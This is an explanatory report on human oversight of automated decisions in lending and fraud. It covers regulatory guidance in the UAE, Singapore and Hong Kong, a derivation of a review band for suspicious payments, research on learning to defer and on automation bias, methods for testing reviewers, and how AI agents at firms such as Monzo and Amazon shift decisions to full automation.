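Only the first of these involves a person in each decision, so a firm's register should normally list a decision with a human on the loop as fully automated. FinBox reads the note as expecting a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases. FinBox sells lending software built around that arrangement, so it benefits if lenders accept this reading. Customers can also request human review, and firms should have an alternative for those who don't want an AI-generated decision.

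The UAE note is not binding, as Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* points out. But the law firm Hadef & Partners (2026) considers it a clear signal of what supervisors will expect. Axxion, a motor claims administrator, warns in *The CBUAE AI Guidance Note* (2026) that the note also draws on binding laws, including the personal data law. A UAE firm should therefore ask its legal team which parts of the note repeat existing duties.

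In Hong Kong, human review depends on the technology and how recently the bank adopted it, whereas the UAE definition depends on the effect on the customer. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stage of using generative AI with customers. It also wanted customers to be able to opt out and request human intervention where practicable, or at least to request a review.

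A bank that refuses loans in the UAE, Singapore and Hong Kong could need different policies. In the UAE, it should plan for a person to decide. In Singapore, it can justify an automated refusal if its controls match the risk. The Hong Kong circular applies only if the decision involves generative AI.

### Deriving the review band

Suspicious transfers are too numerous for a rule that a person reads them all. A review band sends only the middle range of scores to a person. To find its limits, a firm compares the average cost of paying, blocking and reviewing a transfer that has a given chance of being fraudulent. The calculation uses six quantities:

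- p is the chance that the payment is fraudulent.
- L is the loss if the firm pays a fraudulent payment.
- F is the cost of blocking a genuine payment.
- c is the cost of one review.
- s is the share of frauds that a reviewer stops.
- t is the share of genuine payments that a reviewer releases.

For transfers with the same p, paying them all costs an average of pL per transfer, and blocking them all costs an average of (1 − p)F. If the software is set to choose the cheaper option, the average cost of deciding without a person is the smaller of these two amounts.

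A review always costs c. The reviewer also misses a share 1 − s of the frauds and wrongly blocks a share 1 − t of the genuine payments, so the average cost is:

c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)(1 − t)F

Suppose paying a fraudulent payment loses £400 (L), blocking a genuine one costs £40 (F) and each review costs £6 (c). Reviewers correctly block 85% of fraudulent payments (s) and release 90% of genuine ones (t). If the probability of fraud is p, the average cost of review is 6 + 60p + 4(1 − p), or 10 + 56p pounds. For a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, paying costs £40 on average, blocking costs £36 and review costs £15.60, so review is the cheapest option. At 1%, paying is cheapest, at £4 compared with £10.56 for review. At 50%, blocking costs £20 and review costs £38, mostly because reviewers release 15% of fraudulent payments, losing £400 each time.

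The lower limit of the band is the point where paying and reviewing cost the same, and the upper limit is where blocking and reviewing do:

Lower limit = (c + (1 − t)F) ÷ (sL + (1 − t)F) = 10 ÷ 344, or about 2.9%

Upper limit = (tF − c) ÷ (tF + (1 − s)L) = 30 ÷ 96, or about 31.3%

Software should therefore pay transfers below 2.9%, block those above 31.3% and send the rest to a person.

#### When the band disappears

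The band depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. If they stop only 60% of frauds and release only 70% of genuine payments, the band shrinks to between about 7.1% and 11.7%. A firm that assumed the better figures would pay for many reviews that made its results worse.

Review saves most where paying and blocking cost the same, which is at p = F ÷ (L + F), or 9.1% here. At that point the saving from each review is:

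(s + t − 1) × LF ÷ (L + F) − c

LF ÷ (L + F) is £36.36, so the better reviewers save at most £21.27 a case and the weaker ones at most £4.91. If the saving is negative even at this point, there is no band.

In the extreme case, reviewers always follow the software. When it recommends paying, they stop no frauds and release every genuine payment, so s is 0 and t is 1. When it recommends blocking, s is 1 and t is 0. Either way, s + t − 1 is zero and each review loses £6. Reviewers who tossed a coin would do no better, because s + t would also be 1. The firm therefore has to measure s and t before relying on a band, ideally with reviewers under normal time pressure.

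#### How the inputs move the band

A single band doesn't suit every payment, because L and F vary between payments. The first row of the table repeats the original example, and each other row changes only what its first column describes.

| Situation | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.9% | 31.3% |
| Weaker reviewers: s = 0.60, t = 0.70 | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| Larger transfer: L = £4,000, F = £400 | 1.3% | 36.9% |
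| Wrong block costs more: F = £200 | 7.2% | 72.5% |
| Each review counted as £15 | 5.5% | 21.9% |

The fourth row matters because customers bear much of the cost of a wrong block. A firm might set F at £40 to cover a phone call and some lost business. If the customer also loses £160 in late fees and wasted travel, the full cost is £200. Raising F from £40 to £200 means that a person, rather than software, decides whether to block a payment with a 50% chance of fraud.

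It also matters whose losses L includes. Under the UK scheme for scam refunds, the sending and receiving firms normally share the reimbursement, so the sending firm's own loss may be about half of what the fraudster takes. If it counts only that loss in L, it will stop fewer frauds than would be best for everyone affected. The firm's risk policy should state whose costs L and F include, because that choice can matter more than the model's accuracy.

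### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a probability, and a fraud score of 87 out of 100 is not necessarily an 87% chance of fraud. Even a model that returns probabilities can be badly calibrated, meaning that its predictions don't match how often fraud occurs. Suppose the model rates a group of transfers at 2%, but 5% of them are fraudulent. Software pays them because 2% is below the review band, at an average cost of £20 each, when review would have cost £12.80 each. Staff can check calibration by grouping past payments by score and comparing each group's predicted and actual fraud rates. This is harder for blocked payments because the firm may never learn whether they were genuine.

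It also assumes that a reviewer is available. If 900 transfers a day fall within the band and analysts can read only 600, the other 300 wait or go through unread. A first-come queue would use some of the 600 reviews on cases near the band's limits, where review saves little. The firm can instead set the cost of a review above £6 in the calculation, narrowing the band until analysts can read every transfer in it. At £15, the band runs from 5.5% to 21.9%. Waiting is also a burden on genuine customers, and a long queue can make review worse than an immediate answer.

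The calculation doesn't account for fairness between groups. People who have recently moved to a country may have short account histories, so more of their genuine transfers could fall within the band and wait for an analyst, even if the total cost across all customers is as low as possible. The calculation also treats a £40 loss the same for everyone, though for some customers that is a week's food. The firm should compare how often it delays or blocks genuine payments from different groups, and it may decide to accept a higher total cost to narrow a gap.

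Customers' rights don't depend on p either. If the law entitles someone to a human decision, the firm can't refuse one because the review would cost £6 and save £4. Following the formula can also lead to outcomes that look harsh in individual cases. In the original example, software blocks every transfer with a 50% chance of fraud, although half of these transfers are genuine. Customers whose genuine transfers are blocked need a quick way to reach someone who can release the money.

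### Learning to defer

A review band sends cases to whichever analyst is free, ignoring that some analysts are better than others at certain kinds of case. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, takes these differences into account. A system is trained on past cases to assign each new case either to software or to a particular analyst. It estimates the likely cost of errors under each option, adds the cost of any analyst time and picks the cheapest option. In the formula, s and t then vary by analyst and by case.

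Limited capacity makes the choice harder. Suppose Maya and Tom can each take one more case today, and the two cases waiting are a house deposit and a suspected account takeover by a thief. Maya makes errors in 5% of house deposit cases and 10% of suspected takeovers, while Tom makes errors in 10% and 40%. Maya is better at both, but she should take the suspected takeover because that gives 0.20 expected errors in total (0.10 + 0.10), compared with 0.45 (0.05 + 0.40) if she takes the deposit. Sending every case to the best analyst would overload Maya, and giving her whichever case came first could leave the suspected takeover to Tom.

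Some versions train the fraud model and the routing together. Others, known as two-stage methods, keep an existing model and learn only the routing, which suits a bank that buys its model from a supplier. Training is difficult because small adjustments to the system usually leave every routing choice the same until one suddenly changes. Researchers therefore train the system to minimise a smoother stand-in for the real cost. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) derives stand-ins and proves that minimising them leads to a perfect router, if one of the permitted type exists. The proof does not show how large the benefit would be in a fraud department.

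#### Evidence from fraud data

Public data for testing these methods on fraud was lacking until *FiFAR* (Alves and colleagues, 2023) introduced a synthetic dataset of bank account fraud. The dataset contains the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts, who differ in their biases and in which facts influence them, and sets realistic limits on how many cases each analyst can take. The researchers, some of them at the fraud software company Feedzai, used 300 test scenarios to compare a method that respects those limits with rejection learning, a simpler method that only decides which cases software should hand over.

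In 2024 the same group described a related method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. The system estimated how likely each analyst was to make an error on each case, then assigned all the cases together to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it cut that cost by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives.

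That is a useful gain if it holds for real staff, but simulated analysts don't get tired, learn from colleagues or change how they work because a system keeps sending them the hardest cases. A bank would need to run its own trial before expecting the same saving.

#### The cost of training and extra information

Many methods need training data that includes every analyst's decision on every past case. If 50 analysts each reviewed the same 20,000 cases at £6 a review, that data would cost £6 million. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes ways to choose which experts to ask about each case, so that the system can be trained on fewer answers. The 2024 fraud method needed only one analyst's decision per case, which is closer to what a bank's records already contain.

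More recent work also considers what information to buy. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank with two fraud models, one for transactions and one for account security. The bank can pay for the account's recent transactions or for a report on device activity. The transactions may help the first model recognize that a purchase from an unfamiliar shop is normal, while the device report may help the second detect a thief. The router chooses the model and the information together, taking both fees and errors into account. The same reasoning could apply to human analysts, who might need to call the customer in one case but only check the payment history in another.

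A few experts are often the best choice for most cases, which creates a training problem that *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses. For example, if only one analyst in a bank understands a rare type of business fraud, a system that learns mainly from common cases may almost never send anything to that analyst. This fault would barely affect the average cost of errors, so the bank should check the rare cases separately.

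A deferral system also determines which customers get human review. The cases it leaves to software are fully automated, and the bank needs to record them that way. Where human review is mandatory, the system may choose the reviewer but must not be able to leave the case to software alone.

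## Testing whether human review changes outcomes

Firms pay for human review because they expect reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. Experiments in lending and fraud show that people sometimes catch these mistakes and sometimes make decisions worse, so a firm has to test its own reviewers.

Reviewers may follow the software despite contrary evidence (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). One team can have both problems, for example if a tired analyst confirms every block while a colleague who distrusts the model releases payments it has correctly flagged.

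A firm's own description of its checks is weak evidence that human review changes outcomes. In government research that the ICO cites, 84% of UK organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Neither figure measures how many mistakes the checks found.

### Evidence from lending

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes how a large US car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more (a 10.2% increase). The software's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower (a 6.8% reduction). According to the published article's abstract, people and software did similarly well on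 simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on complex and risky ones.

These underwriters decided in place of the software, so the experiment does not show what happens when people review its advice. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a closer test, run with Credit2B, a company that gives suppliers credit scores and recommended credit limits for their business customers. In November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the 428 suppliers in the experiment got an on-screen slider for adjusting the recommended limits.

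Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than suppliers without it. Over the next two months, their customers' payment defaults fell by 13% more. The improvement came mainly from private businesses without social media accounts, about which the model probably had little information. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, more discretion led to worse payment records. Total orders grew much faster in the group with the slider, so those suppliers may have accepted the risk knowingly.

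The result is encouraging but limited. The follow-up was short, the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and one of them sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The other suppliers could also depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It also studied credit between businesses, which differs from consumer lending.

Later work clarifies when discretion helps. For *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu ran a field experiment in which evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gains came from a small number of corrections, often where the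 algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. The corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad approvals, but too much disagreement made decisions worse. Lu gives no effect sizes.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result from a Chinese small-business lender. It covers loans approved in 2024 by officers who saw an AI recommendation and then met each applicant online for about 30 minutes. For each loan, it compares the profit under the officer's terms with the estimated profit under the AI's terms. The officers' decisions lowered profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they raised it in 52% of cases and the median effect was close to zero.

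Results varied widely around the average, with the middle half of loans spread over more than six percentage points. Officers added more value when they used information that is hard to put into a model, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. But the study was not a randomised experiment, and it covered only approved loans, so it cannot show whether the officers' refusals were right. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. The lender had brought officers back partly because the AI was refusing too many applicants, so profit per loan was not the lender's only aim.

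### Evidence from fraud analysts

Fraud experiments are closer to a payments firm's daily work. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues asked three professional analysts to review real payments to an online retailer, taken from the retailer's review band. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six facts that had most affected the score.

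With the details alone, the analysts decided 62% of cases correctly and took about 60 seconds per case. With the score, they took 45 seconds, but accuracy fell to 51%. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, depending on the method, but the increase was not statistically significant. The analysts reviewed 200 payments in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explanation method.

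Half of the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, the real fraud rate of 15% and 500 payments in each condition. It also let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. This time the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% and cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds. Explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and explanations made of randomly chosen facts worked about as well as real ones.

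Even the better result needs careful interpretation. Since 85% of the payments were genuine, an analyst who approved every payment would have been 85% accurate. The analysts caught about 49% of the fraud with or without the score, far below the 85% detection rate assumed in the earlier review-band example. The revenue lost through wrong decisions fell only from 9.5% to 8.9% of the possible total, a difference that could be due to chance.

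The 2022 experiment is the better guide because its conditions were closer to real work. But both experiments relied on three people and on payments from 2019. The analysts also saw the details-only cases first, so practice may partly explain why they were faster later.

### Evidence on discrimination

A firm may also expect reviewers to notice when software treats groups unfairly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 test of this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. One group decided alone, another received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from an AI that favoured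 men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those advised by the discriminatory AI tended to favour men. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. Biased advice can therefore shift a group's decisions even when its members often ignore it. The stakes were a few euros, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how large the effect would be at a bank.

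### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems without correcting them. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these rules require, but the rules make the software look safe, so agencies may adopt systems they should have fixed or rejected. When a decision goes wrong, people may blame the reviewer instead of those who chose the system. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable and that any proposed oversight works.

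Green's earlier research with Chen supports the first step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes their 2019 experiment, in which participants made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Levitina (2024) similarly argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that human oversight under EU law may fail or even harm people unless firms keep assessing how well it works.

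Green wrote about governments, but a bank could make the same mistake. Its risk committee might approve a fraud model with a high error rate because an analyst will check every block. If the analyst misses most of the errors, the bank's decisions will be worse because the committee relied on that review to approve a poor model.

The main argument for human review is that reviewers know relevant facts that the model doesn't take into account. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, a German research institute, draws on interviews with people involved in bank lending. It describes an adviser who did not expect the bank to be able to offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker suggested processing the application manually. The caseworker understood that the parents' income was low for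 an ordinary and temporary reason.

Interviews can show that this happens, but not how often or whether the borrowers repay. *Second Opinions* offers stronger evidence from LendingClub, a US online lender that randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Reviewers' changes to interest rates helped predict who would default, even after the researchers accounted for the AI's prediction. In medicine, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

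Green's argument would gain support if reviewers missed errors visible in the file, or if firms kept faulty models because they had reviewers. Evidence that overrides usually proved correct, especially when based on facts the model lacked, would support the reply. The lending studies provide some evidence for the reply, while the Joint Research Centre's experiment supports Green's doubts about people as a safeguard against bias.

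Both could be true of the same bank, where underwriters might recognise parental leave but fail to correct the model's bias against applicants from another country. A firm should therefore not rely on reviewers to correct a known fault in a model until it has measured how often they do.

### Agreement and time

An agreement rate alone is weak evidence of the quality of review. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those 30. Another overrides 30 cases at random, which on average corrects about one error and creates about 29 new ones. Both reviewers agree with the software 97% of the time, but the first leaves no errors and the second leaves about 58, nearly twice as many as the software made alone.

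Time per case can show that careful review was impossible. An analyst who handles 250 alerts in a 7.5-hour shift has an average of 108 seconds for each (27,000 seconds ÷ 250), before breaks, phone calls and meetings. The analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment averaged 79 seconds without a score, so 108 seconds might be enough for a simple card payment, but it would not be enough to read six months of bank statements before closing an account.

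The average review time can mislead, so the firm should look at the whole distribution. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on 200 alerts and seven minutes on the other 50 also averages 108 seconds. That may be sensible if the 200 were obvious. To find out, an experienced colleague can carefully review some of the quick cases and record how long each review takes and whether the answers change. System logs should also record which documents the analyst opened, because a case can stay on the screen while the analyst is away.

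### Whether overrides proved correct

The later outcome of an override can show whether the reviewer was right to depart from the recommendation. Suppose underwriters approve 100 loans that the model would have refused, and the model predicted 25 defaults among them. If only 12 borrowers default, the underwriters probably knew something that the model's prediction did not reflect. The lender should check that the loan terms match those the model assumed, because halving a loan also makes it easier to repay.

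Refusals are harder to check because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If it judges reviewers only by defaults, they can improve their record by refusing more people. Where the law permits, the lender can approve a small random sample of applicants just below its usual threshold and see whether they repay. Otherwise it has to rely on people deciding the cases a second time.

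The firm should also count overrides that made the outcome worse. If a team corrected 40 errors in a month but introduced 35, it reduced the total by only five.

### Blind second decisions

In a blind second decision, another reviewer decides the case without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. The firm should choose the cases at random and also remove indirect clues, such as a queue called "high risk" or a note that quotes the score.

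Suppose the original reviewers agree with the software in 98% of cases, but the blind reviewers agree with it in only 85%. This suggests that the recommendation influences the original reviewers, though it may improve their decisions. A small panel, also unaware of the recommendation, can decide the cases where the two reviewers disagree. If the panel usually sides with the blind reviewer, the recommendation is probably causing the original reviewers to make mistakes.

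Some disagreement between reviewers is normal. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, analysts who had no score agreed with each other only about 77% of the time on a small shared set of payments. A firm should measure how often two blind reviewers disagree before it treats a difference between blind and ordinary reviewers' decisions as evidence of automation bias.

### Planting wrong recommendations

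The most direct test is to give reviewers recommendations that the firm knows are wrong. Staff copy closed cases with known correct answers, reverse the recommendation in some of the copies and add all the copies to the ordinary queue. The system must stop test results from reaching customers. Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not which cases belong to them. The firm also needs copies with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

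Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%. With so few cases, the 95% interval, a range of plausible values for the true catch rate, is wide, at roughly 18% to 45%. The firm can be fairly confident that reviewers miss more than half of such errors, but it cannot tell whether they catch a fifth or two-fifths. If they caught 48 of 160, also 30%, the interval would narrow to about 23% to 38%.

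A low catch rate can result from automation bias or from reviewers lacking skill or information. The firm can check which is more likely by giving the reviewers 40 similar cases without a recommendation. If they decide 28 correctly (70%), the wrong recommendations were probably misleading them, and hiding or delaying the recommendation may help. If they again get only 12 right, they need better information or training.

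Planted errors should be rare and realistic. If reviewers find one planted error in every ten cases, they will start looking for them, and their catch rate will overstate how they normally perform. The test should include both wrongful blocks and wrongful approvals, since a team may be good at catching only one kind.

Some decisions have no agreed correct answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under the Act must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that EU discrimination law depends heavily on context. This makes it hard to establish that a system unduly influenced a reviewer. A firm can still give different reviewers two copies of a file that differ only in the applicant's name or nationality. If the outcomes differ consistently over many pairs, something other than the applicants' finances is affecting the decisions.

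### Designing the review

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the score should reduce its influence on them. The evidence is indirect, because neither fraud experiment had analysts record an answer and then reconsider it after seeing the score. Their results also conflict on whether the score helps or harms accuracy. Deciding without the score also takes longer. At the speeds Amarasinghe and colleagues measured, 250 alerts would take 5.5 hours without the score and 3.6 hours with it. A firm could reserve this method for severe decisions, such as account closures, and for a random sample of the rest. The answers recorded before the score appears would also serve as blind decisions.

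Showing the software's reasons helped the loan evaluators in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but it did not help the fraud analysts. This may be because an evaluator can compare the reasons with a detailed application and notice a contradiction, while an analyst with less than a minute to decide may just have more to read. A firm should test explanations on its own cases rather than rely on whether staff like them. With one type of explanation, fraud analysts felt sure about 36% of their decisions, up from 24%, but the decisions did not improve.

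Chen and colleagues' findings at the Chinese lender give some support for workload limits. Officers contributed less to profit during the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner, but the effect was small, at 3.6% to 5.5% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the results varied). Complex applications had a larger effect, at 10% to 20.5%. Limiting the number of cases may therefore help less than giving complex cases more time or sending them to someone who knows the applicant's industry.

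Targets can also distort reviewers' judgement. At the same lender, officers contributed less when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. In July 2024 the lender began explicitly counting defaults in officers' evaluations. Several problems linked to incentives and personal connections then shrank, but the pressure to keep up with colleagues did not. The harm from fatigue and complexity grew, perhaps because officers had more to think about.

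Targets that penalise overrides encourage reviewers to agree with the system. Extra work can also act as a penalty, such as when confirming a block takes one click but releasing the payment requires a written reason and a manager's approval. The slider experiment suggests that such obstacles matter, because suppliers departed from the recommendations more often once the system made it easy to do so. A firm can require a short reason for both choices and judge reviewers on whether their decisions were right, including when they agreed with the system.

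Reviewers also need feedback and clear guidance. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override the AI and said they rarely learned whether decisions had been correct. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

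### When test results change the class

A recommendation-only entry should be reclassified as fully automated when the evidence shows that nobody considers the cases or can change their outcome. Poor judgement alone doesn't justify reclassification, because a reviewer who reads every file but often gets the answer wrong is still deciding, even if those errors may waste the firm's money and harm customers.

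| Test result | Actual class to record |
|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm cases without opening the file | Fully automated for those cases |
| Reviewers read the file, but overrides never take effect | Fully automated |
| Reviewers consider every case and nearly always agree, and blind decisions support them | Recommendation-only |
| Reviewers consider every case but catch few planted errors | Recommendation-only, while the firm redesigns the review and tests it again |

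A catch rate of 12 out of 40 is not enough by itself to classify the decisions. Suppose eight reviewers each received five planted errors. Two caught all five, one caught two, and five caught none. Missing all five is weak evidence against any one reviewer, because someone with a true catch rate of 30% would do so about one time in six. The logs may provide enough evidence to decide. If the five reviewers who caught none confirmed their cases within seconds without opening the files, their cases belong in a separate entry as fully automated.

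If a law or policy requires a person to be involved in the decision, changing the actual class exposes a breach. If nothing requires a person and the tests show that reviewers add no value, the firm can end the review once any required customer safeguards are in place. The entry's class changes to fully automated on the day the review stops.

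## Keeping the classes correct as systems change

A correct register entry can become wrong if the system changes and nobody updates the entry. Suppose fraud rises and a team lowers the score at which software blocks transfers from 90 to 80. Software now blocks transfers that score between 80 and 90, which analysts used to decide. This change moves those transfers from recommendation-only to fully automated, even though the team thinks of it as tuning.

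A supplier's update can have a similar effect. If a new version of its model gives the same payments higher scores, more of them exceed the threshold and analysts consider fewer customers' cases. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), describes a large bank's software for screening new accounts. The software passes an application, rejects it or sends it to a person, and the bank used the reviewed cases to tune the software. Each round of tuning could change how many applications a person considered.

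A backlog can trigger a rule that staff have forgotten. For example, a claims system might refuse any claim that has waited ten days. As long as staff clear claims in four days, the rule never runs, and the register correctly shows that a person decides. After a surge, claims wait eleven days and the system starts refusing them.

Staff cuts are harder to notice because nothing in the software changes. Ten analysts working 7.5-hour shifts have 270 seconds for each of 1,000 cases a day. If the firm keeps four of them and the volume rises to 1,800, they have 60 seconds per case. The log still lists an analyst for every case, but some analysts may have stopped reading the files.

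### Events that should trigger a new check

| Event | What staff check |
|---|---|
| A threshold, rule or review band changes | How many of last month's cases would take a different route under the new setting |
| A model changes, or a supplier updates its product | Whether scores shift on the same cases, and whether the product now acts as well as scores |
| An AI agent gets new instructions, tools or permissions | Which outcomes it can now cause without a person |
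| A queue gets a new time limit, default or scheduled job | What happens if nobody acts |
| Waiting time reaches half of a queue's limit | Whether the default will soon start to run |
| Time per case falls by a quarter, or overrides nearly stop | Whether reviewers still open and consider the files |
| The law, the firm's policy, a product or a customer group changes | Whether the required class is still correct |
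| A complaint or audit reveals an unknown route | Whether the route needs its own entry |

The limits of a half and a quarter are only starting points, and each firm should choose its own.

Firms usually check new software before they release it, but some of these events bypass that check. OnePay, a US financial services company, feeds its compliance procedures directly to an agent that investigates money-laundering alerts, so an edit to a procedure changes the agent's reasoning without a code change. Unit21, which sells such agents, lets customers turn on automatic closure of alerts separately for each agent and queue, so changing one setting can change a decision's class.

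The owner of an entry should report the change and propose a class. Someone in risk or compliance who isn't responsible for the team's costs should approve the actual class, and the legal team should confirm the required class. If the change removes a person from a decision, both approvals should come before the change goes live. There may not be time for that during a fraud attack at night, so an on-call manager could approve a temporary threshold that expires after 48 hours unless the usual approvers extend it.

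Supervisors expect people to answer for these changes. Raymond Chan of the HKMA said the authority would never accept a bank blaming a machine for a problem, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm, stays in place after a review of AI for the FCA. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the regulator to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

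### AI agents that investigate cases

AI agents are now the most likely reason for an entry to become false. They can take over a reviewer's work one step at a time, and SR 26-2 excludes them from the US guidance on models. Typically, after an alert, an agent collects the customer's profile, payments and press coverage, writes a conclusion and proposes closing the case, and an analyst then signs the report.

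A decision about whether to reopen a frozen account is advisory as long as the analyst considers the evidence and can refuse to sign. A written explanation used to be fairly good evidence that the analyst had considered the case, because someone had to read the file to write it. The agent now writes the explanation before the analyst opens the case, so the firm needs other evidence, such as which documents the analyst opened and what they changed.

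#### Firms that keep a person's decision

At the payments company Stripe, an agent researches each question in a compliance review, and a human reviewer must answer it. Phillippi and Cui (2026) report in *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* that the median handling time fell by 26% and that reviewers' helpfulness ratings stayed above 96%. They give no error rate, and a reviewer may find a wrong answer helpful if it is well written. The reviewer's answers also inform the agent's later questions, so a mistake the reviewer accepts early can affect the rest of the case.

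OnePay's agent investigates each alert and recommends an outcome, and an analyst always makes the final decision. OnePay publishes no volumes or error rates. First National Bank of Omaha cut the time spent on sanctions alerts and enhanced customer checks by 50%, according to *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* by Nasdaq Verafin, the bank's supplier. Crosman (2026) reports in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* that the bank itself also says its agents halve research time.

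Reviews could be shorter because analysts spend less time searching or less time thinking. Stripe's analysts had spent up to 80% of their time gathering documents, so the agent's 26% time saving could have come entirely from that work. None of these firms reports search time and judgement time separately.

A smaller deployment shows how an agent can influence a case before the formal decision. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminal money. It had been live for a month, and monthly alerts rose from 211 under the old rules to 302. The three full-time analysts had about 100 alerts each that month, so they had time to read them. But they said the written summaries helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before they began a full investigation, so a misleading summary could prevent one.

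#### Firms that let software decide

The UK bank Monzo deliberately changed the class of some decisions. When its systems flagged a payment, an investigator used to read the customer's explanation, sometimes hours later. Now a language model agent turns the customer's answers and evidence into structured data, and fraud models use that data to estimate the risk. Software then lets the payment proceed or sends it to an investigator. The agent's part takes less than ten seconds.

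In *Combining generative AI and predictive modelling to fight financial crime*, Monzo reports that the agent increased the number and value of authorised frauds prevented by over 20%, while fewer legitimate payments went to human reviewers. Monzo stresses that the language model doesn't decide whether a payment is fraudulent. That doesn't affect the class, because a payment that proceeds without an investigator is fully automated whichever program makes the decision. The change still needs to be recorded in the register, even though it seems to have helped customers.

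Monzo's customer service agent changed more gradually. According to Monzo's *Engineering the Future of Customer Operations*, staff first checked every message before it was sent. Monzo then let the agent reply directly while staff checked all conversations afterwards, and later only a shrinking sample. It has since extended the agent to ordering replacement cards. For any decision the agent communicated, the class changed when staff stopped checking messages before they were sent, even though they still read every conversation afterwards.

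Amazon uses software agents to investigate possible sanctions matches. It screens about 2 billion transactions a day, and other software removes the weak matches first. Amazon says the agents automate decisions for over 60% of its volume, and cases below a confidence threshold go to a person. On historical decisions, the agents reached 96% accuracy, 96% precision and 100% recall. If a positive result means a real match, about 4% of the matches they confirmed were wrong and they missed no real ones.

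Amazon doesn't say how many real matches the test contained. If it contained only 50, agents that miss almost 6% of real matches would still catch all of them about one time in twenty. Amazon also says its agents outperform people, but the historical decisions it tested them against may include people's mistakes.

dLocal, a Uruguayan payments company, automatically checks merchants' websites for prohibited goods. In controlled evaluations, software completed up to 75% of reviews without a person, as AWS's *How dLocal automated compliance reviews using Amazon Quick Automate* reports. Rejections go to a reviewer, but the software marks a website it can't open as non-compliant. If that mark alone stopped a merchant's payments, it would be a fully automated adverse outcome and would need its own entry.

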